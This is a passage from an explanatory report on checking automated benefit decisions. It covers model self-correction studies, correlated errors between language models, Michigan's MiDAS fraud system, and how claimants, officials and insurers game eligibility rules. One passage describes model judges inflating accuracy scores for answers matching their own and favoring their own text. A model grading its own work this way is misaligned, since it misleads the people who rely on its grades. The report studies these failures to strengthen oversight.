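| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, multiple-choice reasoning | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

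In the logic puzzles, the model looks for true or false values that satisfy a formula, so it can check a solution by substituting the values. No model changed more than 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on these puzzles. On expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Across the reasoning tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65).

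Some of these gains may come from the extra computation rather than from the review. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's answers over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with voting.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

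Self-review combines three tasks. In the example claim, the model would have to detect that the $286.50 payment is wrong, trace the error to the misread wage, and correct the wage to $1,450. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and correction separately on the wrong solutions that three older models gave to 500 school math problems.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognized as wrong | Corrected when asked to check |
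| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it recognized, probably because a model asked to check a solution may simply solve the problem again and get it right. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the question, which are harder to correct. That is plausible, but DeepSeek corrected five of 30 errors, and 30 is too small a sample to establish that it was worse than the others. Li also tested only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100% on detection. GPT-3.5's score of 82% therefore doesn't show that it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

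Li then gave each model the error location that the model had identified. Success fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude. Li writes that the hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. Inaccurate locations may explain the declines. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models reviewing continuous text tend to place an error later than where it began, and that they locate errors better when the reasoning is split into separate steps. In the running claim, a reviewer that placed the error in the calculation would redo it and get $286.50 again.

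An agency can use a model to detect possible errors without trusting it to correct them. In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose the software refers every answer it would change to a person. Staff then receive 63 claims, of which 25 contain errors. The other 38 answers were already right, so referring them causes false alarms instead of wrong payments.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model may also be worse at correcting an error because the error is in its own output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the text that the model had supposedly just written. The tests ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

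blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own text ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

When 14 open models that don't produce long reasoning before they answer were tested, they corrected errors in their own text 64.5% less often, on average, than the same errors in a user's message. This relative drop is called the blind spot. For example, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since these models often corrected the same error when a user supplied it.

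Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. One model, Qwen3-14B, went from 12% correct to 87%, slightly above its score in reasoning mode. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary chat examples rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Every test item contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

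The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring errors as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may therefore struggle to spot their own real errors whether the text is presented as theirs or someone else's. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results, even for planted errors. A range of open models, including models without special training in long reasoning, often corrected errors placed in their reasoning.

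Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), they check individual steps about 19 times per problem, and these checks correct errors before the model reaches an answer. They also recheck the finished answer about six times, but mostly repeat it whether or not it is right. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of rechecks confirm earlier work, and treats this as a sign of wasted effort. But if 90% of the steps are right, a perfect checker would also confirm 90% of them, so it matters more how many wrong steps the model confirms.

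Training can make models better at checking their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training in verification.

The older findings therefore hold only in part. Self-review no longer generally lowers accuracy, and reasoning models correct many mistakes before they answer. An October 2026 paper, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, still describes self-correction without outside feedback as limited, though it relies partly on Li's results from older models. Self-correction still seems limited when the model has no clear way to test its answer. These experiments used puzzles and exam questions, so an agency would have to measure on its own files how often self-review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones.

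### How shared errors weaken a second check

Even a competent checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the original decision-maker. Suppose two checkers each err on a share p of cases, and r is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both err on the same case is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from errors that tend to occur together. With p = 10%, independent checkers both err on 0.1² = 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both err on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of cases.

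The effect on 10,000 claims, of which the first checker gets 1,000 wrong, is as follows:

| Correlation r | Both checkers wrong | First checker's errors that the second gets right | Claims on which exactly one is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 720 | 1,440 |
| 0.5 | 550 | 450 | 900 |
| 0.8 | 820 | 180 | 360 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

As the correlation rises, the checkers disagree less often, but each still gets 1,000 claims wrong. A manager might mistake the drop in disagreements for an improvement.

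Engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

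Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, the researchers would have had to repeat the whole experiment about 5,000 times to expect one such case. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog, they rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. They attributed the shared failures to some parts of a problem being harder than others, which leads people working separately to make similar mistakes there.

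Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably do little to reduce the faults behind the shared failures. Cost used to be another objection to the method. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people are now experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Lower cost doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, however, especially if one model writes every version.

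### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 general-knowledge questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys two of the best models may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

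This 60% covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it is not the r in the formula. Both quantities matter to a reviewer. With a correlation of 0.5, both checkers are wrong on 550 of the 10,000 claims. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, 330 errors pass without a disagreement to reveal them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two quantities by taking all pairs of answers with at least one error and measuring the share in which both are wrong in the same way. Here that share would be 330 out of 1,450, or 23%.

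Shared errors remain common on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper presents as evidence of collective knowledge that voting fails to recover. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, if each question had four options, 15 random guesses would include the right one about 98.7% of the time.

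Shared errors also help explain why models can be too generous when they judge their own work. Kim and colleagues graded models by using another model's answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as right when they matched its own. It also marked down stronger models for correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Some researchers have also described self-preference, a bias in which a model favors text that it wrote. An agency that uses a model to grade decision letters written by that same model could therefore get an inflated accuracy figure, and should compare the model's grades with people's checks of a set of letters.

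### Four ways to improve the check

An agency can give the model a fresh context, use a different model, hand the check to a calculator or rule engine, or obtain new evidence. For the claim with the misread wage, these remedies work as follows:

| Remedy | What happens in the running claim | Errors that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh context | The same model reads the stub in a new session, without its first answer | Anything the model misreads every time |
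| Different model | A model from another company reads the stub | Errors that both models make, for example because of a bad scan |
| Calculator or rule engine | A program finds that 100 hours × $14.50 is $1,450, not $1,045 | Wrong figures that satisfy the rules |
| New evidence | The employer reports a wage of $1,450 | Mistakes in the employer's records |

Using a fresh context requires few extra resources and prevents the first answer from influencing the second. Tsui's results suggest that it may help only modestly, because models caught at best about one in ten natural errors when these were presented as someone else's. A different model should usually do better, because it has different weaknesses. In Demir's experiment, requiring a second model to agree roughly halved the wrong citations but also increased unnecessary referrals.

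A calculator or rule engine won't make the same arithmetic or logic mistakes as a language model. Stechly and colleagues recommend having the model propose answers and a reliable program accept or reject them. Their programs could recognize every correct solution, but no rule can do that for a wage. If software keeps rereading a pay stub until the numbers fit, it may settle on 100 hours at $10.45, which gives exactly $1,045. An agency should limit the number of attempts and refer the claim if the readings conflict.

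New evidence usually costs the most, but it is the only one of the four that would reliably expose a skillfully altered stub.

### What disagreement between models can reveal

Unlike disagreement about a wage, where at least one reading must be wrong, disagreement about how to interpret a text may mean that it supports several answers. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Models Disagree*, using 1,260 public comments on a proposed US Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-aid benefits. Agencies must consider such comments before issuing a final rule, and some now use language models to sort them.

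Four models labeled each comment as support or opposition and named its main argument in a word or two. On 150 comments that the researchers had labeled, the models' average accuracy on support or opposition was 93% to 96%. But all four gave the same main argument for only 18 comments, or 1.4%, and they gave three or four different arguments for 78%. For example, a convenience-store worker wrote that the rule ignored what his customers buy and would make perishable food go to waste. GPT-5.4 labeled this "small store burden" and Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but officials who read only one model's summary would get a different picture of the objections depending on the model, and the accuracy score for support and opposition would not reveal this.

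The 1.4% rate of full agreement depends partly on how the researchers grouped similar labels, for which they had no principled cut-off. It is also too low to help staff choose which comments to read, since the models disagreed in some way on nearly all of them. When the researchers then gave the models 17 categories written by experts, full agreement rose to 29.9%. For 266 comments, the models still chose three or four different categories or disagreed about whether the comment expressed support or opposition. An agency could reasonably have people read those comments first.

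The increase in agreement doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. With only 17 categories, the models had fewer ways to differ, and the accuracy of the categories they chose ranged from 41% to 70%. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed disagreement without resolving it.

In a smaller test with 40 comments, the models saw one another's labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, every time to one similar to another model's. A person who had labeled the same comments also saw the models' labels and changed 21 labels, nine of them to ideas that no model had proposed in the first round. One comment described a rural county in Wisconsin with few shops and little transport. After seeing the other labels, the models agreed more closely on access to food, while the person chose food insecurity, a broader problem, in both rounds.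 This was one person's reading and doesn't prove the models wrong, but an agency that read only the disputed comments could miss such a point. Staff should therefore also read some of the comments on which the models agree.

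## Telling manipulation from honest error

An employer's report can show that a wage of $1,045 in the file is false, but not how it got there. The cause affects what the agency may do next. The agency can correct an honest error and perhaps ask for the money back, whereas a finding of fraud usually leads to a penalty and sometimes to prosecution.

Manipulation, unlike error, is a deliberate attempt to get a decision that the true facts and the rules do not support. An official can manipulate a claim without the claimant's knowledge. Gaming means adapting behavior or answers to a known decision rule, which a claimant can do with or without lying.

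### Four versions of one claim

In each of these versions of the running claim, the system records a monthly wage of $1,045 and pays $286.50.

| What happened | True wage | Employer's report | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk types 1,045 instead of 1,450 | $1,450 | Conflicts | Honest error |
| The claimant writes $1,045 although she knows she earns $1,450 | $1,450 | Conflicts | Manipulation |
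| The claimant cuts her hours from 100 to about 72 a month to get a higher benefit | $1,045 | Agrees | Gaming, but not manipulation |
| The claimant says she usually earns $1,450 but made $1,045 in one slow month, and her caseworker enters the slow month to help her | $1,450 | Conflicts | Manipulation by an official |

Cutting her hours is not manipulation because her wage really is $1,045, and the rules grant $286.50 to someone with that wage. It also leaves her $283.50 worse off, since she gives up $405 in wages to gain $121.50 in benefit, so it makes sense only if the free time is worth at least that much to her. Most people who cut their hours probably have another reason, such as a sick child, and their records look exactly the same as hers. A program could penalize deliberate cuts, but it would have to establish each person's reason.

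Whether the caseworker's entry counts as manipulation depends on the program's rules. If the rules require staff to use the lowest recent month, the entry is correct. If they require a typical month, he has changed an input to obtain a payment that the claimant isn't due, even though she told the truth and did earn $1,045 in one month.

Comparing the claim with the employer's report exposes all three false entries, but the gap is $405 in each case. To tell the entries apart, the agency needs evidence about the people involved, such as who entered the figure, what they knew at the time and how they explain it. A change log can show who entered the figure but not why they did so.

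Repeated errors in a claimant's favor are weaker evidence of manipulation than they look. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the claimant, five in a row would all favor her only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But claimants tend to report the mistakes that cost them money, and the agency then corrects those, so the mistakes left in an honest person's file may mostly be in her favor.

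### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated the step from a mismatch to a finding of intent. A federal judge set out how its system, MiDAS, worked in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers had paid with what claimants had declared, and opened a case if it found a discrepancy. Staff could also open one.
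2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, the agency's rules required a finding that the claimant had intentionally misled it. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
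4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. They explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had done it on purpose.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS started taking tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

None of these steps tested intent, and the court found that MiDAS had no programming to do so. Staff could make the decision instead of the software, but they applied the same rules, so anyone who followed them would also find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered.

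The agency had also made honest mistakes harder to report. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as the option to say that an overpayment resulted from a mistake. CSG also recommended clearer wording and review by an examiner. The agency's new form did not explain what the claimant was suspected of, or warn her that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

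Failing to reply is poor evidence of a lie. Suppose 60% of people who lied ignore a questionnaire, and 40% of honest people also ignore it because they have moved or no longer check their account. An unanswered questionnaire would raise the odds of a lie by a factor of only 1.5. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Her former employer claimed she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, and in May 2014 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. She admitted she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails, but a person who no longer claims benefits might well do that, and deleting them has no bearing on why she left her job.

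Another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the questionnaire and fraud notices went to her old address. The system's log labels the decisions in her case "batch", meaning automatic, and shows that each took a few seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Mendyk told the court that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake, but in an earlier settlement with the agency she had admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. The wage discrepancy doesn't show whether she lied or signed the settlement to end the dispute.

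Sometimes the discrepancy itself was false. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period, but the Michigan agency also treated the resulting discrepancy as fraud. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records also point to a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often issued fraud accusations based on incomplete information.

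A manager who judged the system by the money it brought the agency would have seen a success and could easily have missed the problem. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest from people accused of fraud had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million.

### Which cases the Michigan figures cover

The 93% error rate comes from a review, completed in November 2016, of some of the decisions made by computer. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent. News From The States credits this review to the state's auditor, but the agency, in a statement published by FOX 17 (2016), describes it as its own work with the US Department of Labor. The agency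 has confirmed that it reviewed more than 20,000 computer-decided cases that year, but the 93% figure seems to come from press reports.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final official count, which covers 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the combined result.

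| Share reversed | Cases covered | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 93% | 22,427 computer-decided cases reviewed in 2016 | Michigan Building Trades |
| 85% | All 40,195 computer-decided cases without an appeal | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 44% | 22,589 cases that the computer started and then referred to an investigator | Michigan Talent Investment Agency |
| 70% | All 62,784 cases without an appeal | WKAR |

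The 85% is the better figure for decisions made by the software alone, because it covers all of those cases except those that people appealed. The rate for investigators' cases was lower, at 44%, but this doesn't prove that investigators halved the errors, since the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. A 44% reversal rate is still very high for fraud accusations that a person had handled.

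According to the Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. By that account, MiDAS often flagged real overpayments but wrongly classified them as fraud. A reversal also does not prove that the person was honest, because in the cases with averaged wages, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were reluctant to do so.

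The number of people wrongly accused is harder to establish. Michigan Public (2022) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. This matches an official figure from May 2017, but that figure counted everyone whose case was under review, and the agency was then upholding about half of the cases it reviewed. The final count of 49,910 people accused also includes those whose fraud findings stood. The agency does not appear to have published the number of people it wrongly accused. Of some 67,700 cases, including those that people had appealed, it reversed about 44,000. If reversals were spread evenly, about 32,000 people had a finding reversed. This is a rough estimate, because some people had several cases and it leaves out successful appeals.

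Still fewer people could seek damages. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the state's supreme court limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. The settlement was for $20 million, on top of $20.8 million in refunds. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified.

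### When changing an input pays

MiDAS treated individual mismatches as proof of intent. Another approach looks for signs of intent across many cases, starting from a model of when people have a reason to change what an agency sees. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. A person with the true input x considers presenting a different input, x′. She changes it when the gain in the decision exceeds the cost of the change:

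benefit with x′ − benefit with x > cost of changing x to x′

Suppose the food-aid program also refuses anyone who earns $1,400 a month or more. The claimant with a wage of $1,450 now gets nothing. If she worked about three and a half hours less, she would earn $1,399 and receive 600 − 0.30 × 1,399 = $180.30 in aid. She would lose $51 in wages but come out ahead. Someone who earns $1,600 would have to give up $201 in wages to get the same aid, and so would lose money. Ignoring the value of free time, the break-even wage is about $1,579.

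If a false statement carries a 5% chance of a $1,000 penalty, its expected cost is $50, regardless of what the person earns. Someone with a wage of $1,600 would lose money by cutting her hours but could gain by lying. However, many people would refuse to lie no matter how much they stood to gain, so a model based only on money will overestimate how often people lie.

The model predicts which inputs people will change, but not whether the changes will be honest. It suggests three statistical signs of gaming: an unusual number of cases just inside a threshold, a sudden shift after people learn the rule, and an official or provider whose cases differ from those of their peers.

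### Bunching in Colombia's poverty score

In the example, people with wages from $1,400 to about $1,579 have a reason to move just below the limit. A chart of declared wages should then show a pile of claims just under $1,400, which economists call bunching, and a gap just above it.

Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover documented this pattern in Colombia in their 2011 paper *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. In 1994 the country introduced a poverty score from 0 to 100, based on household interviews about matters such as housing, schooling and possessions. Municipalities ran the interviews, and 47 was the cut-off for many programs. From 1997, municipal officials had access to the formula. Camacho and Conover compared the distribution of scores year by year. In the early years it was fairly smooth around the cut-off, but after officials received the formula, it dropped sharply at 47,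 with many more households just below the cut-off than just above it. The drop was larger where elections for mayor were closely contested. Camacho and Conover also found batches of interviews with identical answers.

The timing is the strongest evidence. If the formula produced some scores more often than others, the drop would have been there from the start. There is also no obvious reason for real poverty to change abruptly at 47 points. The link with elections suggests that local politicians wanted credit for handing out benefits. If so, officials rather than families were probably responsible for many of the false answers.

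Bunching can also come from honest corrections. Suppose 200 households score just above the cut-off and 200 just below it, and interviewers' mistakes have put 30 in each group on the wrong side. The 30 households wrongly above the line lose a benefit, so they ask for a new interview and move below it. The 30 wrongly below it have no reason to complain. There are now 230 households just below the line and 170 just above it, although nobody has lied. Such corrections would become more common once people knew where the line was. They would not explain the identical answers, but an interviewer who copied forms to save time could produce those without meaning to help any particular family.

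An agency can investigate by reinterviewing a random sample of households on each side of the line, using interviewers from elsewhere. If the honest explanation is correct, most households that had moved below the line would keep their new scores.

### Anticipating manipulation in Kenya

In Colombia, the researchers had to infer what people did after the rule became known. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) tested this directly with a field experiment in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that imitated "digital credit" apps, which lend money on the basis of phone use. Their app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to a decision rule.

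In the first phase, the researchers randomly assigned people simple rules, such as a reward for making more calls or receiving more texts in a week. The average payout was similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80. The random assignment let the researchers estimate how hard each kind of behavior is to change. People found outgoing calls and texts easier to change than incoming ones, and texts easier than calls. They could change the average length of their calls more easily than its variability. People who described themselves as good with technology adapted more easily.

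The second phase used these estimates to design better rules. In the basic version of the model, a person gains β for each unit of a behavior, and the cost of changing it grows with the square of the change:

gain from changing = β(x′ − x) − (c ÷ 2)(x′ − x)²

The gain is largest when x′ − x = β ÷ c. If a rule pays 10 shillings per text and c is 0.5, a person sends 20 extra texts. She receives 200 shillings for them, at a cost to her equivalent to 100 shillings. Someone who finds texting easier, with c at 0.25, sends 40. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the developer could subtract 20 from each total. Because people differ in how many they add, the number of texts becomes a less reliable guide to what they are really like. A developer who knows these costs can give more weight to behaviors that are harder to change.

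The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. They varied how much people knew about the app's rule. Disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by 17% on average for standard rules, but by only 6% for rules designed to account for manipulation.

Outside an experiment, a sudden increase in texting could have an honest cause, such as a new job or a cheaper phone plan. Random assignment deals with this because new jobs and phone plans should be about equally common under every rule. An agency that announces a rule to everybody on the same day can't make that comparison. If declared wages fall the month after it publishes an income limit, a worsening local economy might be the reason.

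The participants also didn't have to lie, since they really sent the texts. The experiment therefore measured how people game a system by changing their real behavior, with small rewards and no penalty. The risk of lying on a benefit form depends on the chance of detection and the punishment, so an agency couldn't apply the Kenyan estimates there. But it could use the same approach to find out which of its inputs people can easily change before it decides how much weight to give them.

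### Comparing the agents who submit cases

The third sign of gaming requires comparing those who submit or handle many cases. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) compare private insurers in Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people. The government pays an insurer more for patients with certain diagnoses, so the insurer has a reason to report diagnoses that its patients don't have. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that such reporting costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

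Looking for unusual insurers may not work, because gaming isn't unusual if most insurers do it. Ranking them by how many diagnoses they report has another problem, since an insurer may have sicker patients. Chang and colleagues assume that each insurer chooses the diagnosis rate d that maximizes

payout at d − λ × cost of reporting d when the true rate is d*

The number λ measures how strongly the insurer is deterred from gaming. In one example, the payout is d and the cost is (d − d*)², so the insurer overstates its rate by 1 ÷ (2λ).

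| | True rate | λ | Overstatement | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer A | 5% | 10 | 5 points | 10% |
| Insurer B | 12% | 30 | 1.7 points | 13.7% |

Insurer A games more than insurer B, even though B reports more diagnoses. An auditor who knows only the reported rates can't work out λ, because the same 10% could come from a healthy group of patients with many false diagnoses or a sicker group with none. Chang and colleagues prove that the auditor can still rank the insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the other's patients. A would report 17% for B's patients, compared with B's 13.7%, so the auditor should start with A. In practice, a statistical model makes this estimate from patients with similar recorded characteristics at different insurers.

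Chang and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew which agents gamed most. It placed the worst offenders higher in its ranking than sorting by payout, random selection or anomaly detection did. On real Medicare claims, the ranking was correlated with the share of for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of driving the gaming. This correlation is encouraging but doesn't test the method's accuracy, because nobody knew the true diagnosis rates.

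An insurer can still rank high because its patients are sicker in ways the records don't show. The model may treat two patients of the same age, sex and district as alike even though one of them chose an insurer for its heart specialists. The method also attributes any excess over the true rate to gaming and assumes that the recorded characteristics are truthful. A careful insurer that tests more patients and finds real diabetes that others miss will appear to be gaming the system.

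In a case about the hospital group Baylor Scott & White Health, a US federal appeals court rejected a whistleblower's statistical analysis as evidence of fraud because there was an obvious alternative explanation, according to PubKGroup's *Obvious Alternate Conclusion Sinks Relator's Statistical Analysis as Evidence of Fraud*. A high rank is a good reason to audit a provider, but the auditor then has to look at individual patients' records.

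An agency could compare its own caseworkers in a similar way. If one caseworker's claimants have unusually low recorded wages, he may be deliberately understating them, or he may handle a district with a lot of seasonal work. Assigning claims to caseworkers at random would largely rule out the second explanation.

### Officials as a source of false or doubtful inputs

Caseworkers' opinions are harder to check than wages, which an employer can confirm. Rotterdam used a statistical model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that its 315 inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments and comments on physical appearance. No register records whether somebody had a good attitude at an interview, so if a caseworker wrote a false comment to protect a client or to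 get him investigated, a consistency check would have nothing to compare it with.

Caseworkers could also change a score without meaning to. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", and in one profile that Lighthouse Reports tested, the missing comment slightly raised the risk score. The caseworker may have left the field blank only because it was hard to hold a conversation. Lighthouse Reports could not establish whether any caseworkers had actively discriminated.

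Rotterdam's model also could not distinguish manipulation from error, because the city had labeled past cases in its training data only "fraud" or "no fraud", and the fraud label covered both deliberate and unintentional violations. A high score therefore meant, at best, that a person resembled others who had broken a rule. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate at finding violations than picking people at random, and random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of recipients.

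An official's override of the software's result is another ambiguous input, because it can correct an error or introduce one. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined 244 cases in which staff who rate veterans' disabilities had overridden a warning or a calculated result. The inspector general checked whether each one followed the rules and projected the results to all 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024.

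| Type of override | Estimated number | Sample | Not warranted | Warranted, but without a valid justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering a new medical examination despite a warning | 660 | 137 | about 480 | about 20 |
| Rating the same symptoms under two diagnoses | 25,900 | 61 | about 4,700 | about 4,700 |
| Three other types, such as changing a calculated start date | 24,100 | 46 | none found | none found |

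About 90% of the overrides were therefore warranted. Staff who changed a start date often had good reason to, since the inspector general had found in 2025 that the calculator could produce wrong dates. In one unwarranted override, an official ignored a warning and used the same foot pain to support two ratings, one for flat feet and one for plantar fasciitis, an inflammation of the sole. The veteran was overpaid by about $3,700. Another unwarranted override led to an overpayment of about $16,000 and an unnecessary examination.

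The two overpayments could have come from a wish to help or from a misunderstanding of a complicated rule, and the inspector general did not find that anyone had acted dishonestly. The written justifications might have helped to show which explanation was right, but staff had no published guidance on what to put in them. The department had also stopped routine reviews of overrides by 2020. One office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review, and some offices' backlogs went back to 2017.

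Even expert reviewers can disagree about whether an override is right. The inspector general found that all 24 sampled changes to the software's disability evaluations were warranted, but the benefits administration's own study, which focused on the same type of override, rated only about 64% of the overrides it reviewed as accurate. If 64% were the true rate, the chance that all 24 would be correct is about 1 in 45,000, so the two reviews must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. An agency has to settle what counts as a correct override before it can use an official's record of overrides as evidence of manipulation.

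### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

People can deliberately adapt to a rule only if they know or can guess it, so agencies have a reason to keep their rules secret. Björkegren and colleagues write that companies usually do the same, and retrain the model when its predictions get worse. They point out that a company using this approach learns about manipulation only by making wrong decisions, which may be tolerable in advertising but can do great harm in government. Secrecy also conflicts with demands for explanations. The European Union's data protection law, for example, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

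Disclosing a system's rules may reduce its predictive performance only modestly. In the Kenyan experiment, the loss was less than 8% once the rules had been adjusted for manipulation. An agency with different inputs might lose more or less, but it can measure the loss rather than assume it would be severe.

Secrecy is least justified for rules about who qualifies. A claimant can't check a decision or appeal effectively unless she knows the income limit, and if she actually works less to stay under it, she is still lawfully entitled to the benefit. Giving a formula only to officials is also dangerous. In Colombia, officials could use it to adjust scores, and families who didn't have it had little chance of noticing.

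Michigan had no such justification for not telling people what would happen if they ignored a questionnaire. A warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding would have prompted more of the honest recipients to answer, without teaching anyone how to cheat. A missing reply would then have been somewhat better evidence of fraud.

The case for secrecy is strongest for scores used to decide whom to investigate. If Rotterdam had published every weight, some people could have changed what they told their caseworkers to avoid a check. But people can't change many of the model's inputs, such as age, so disclosing those would have helped nobody cheat. Disclosure also let outsiders discover how much being young or having poor Dutch raised a person's score. A reasonable compromise is to publish the list of inputs and tell people which facts led to a check, while withholding the exact weights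 of the few inputs that are easy to fake. The agency should still show those weights to independent auditors, because otherwise nobody outside it could tell whether it was withholding them to prevent cheating or to avoid criticism.

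## Forged documents, altered records and hidden instructions

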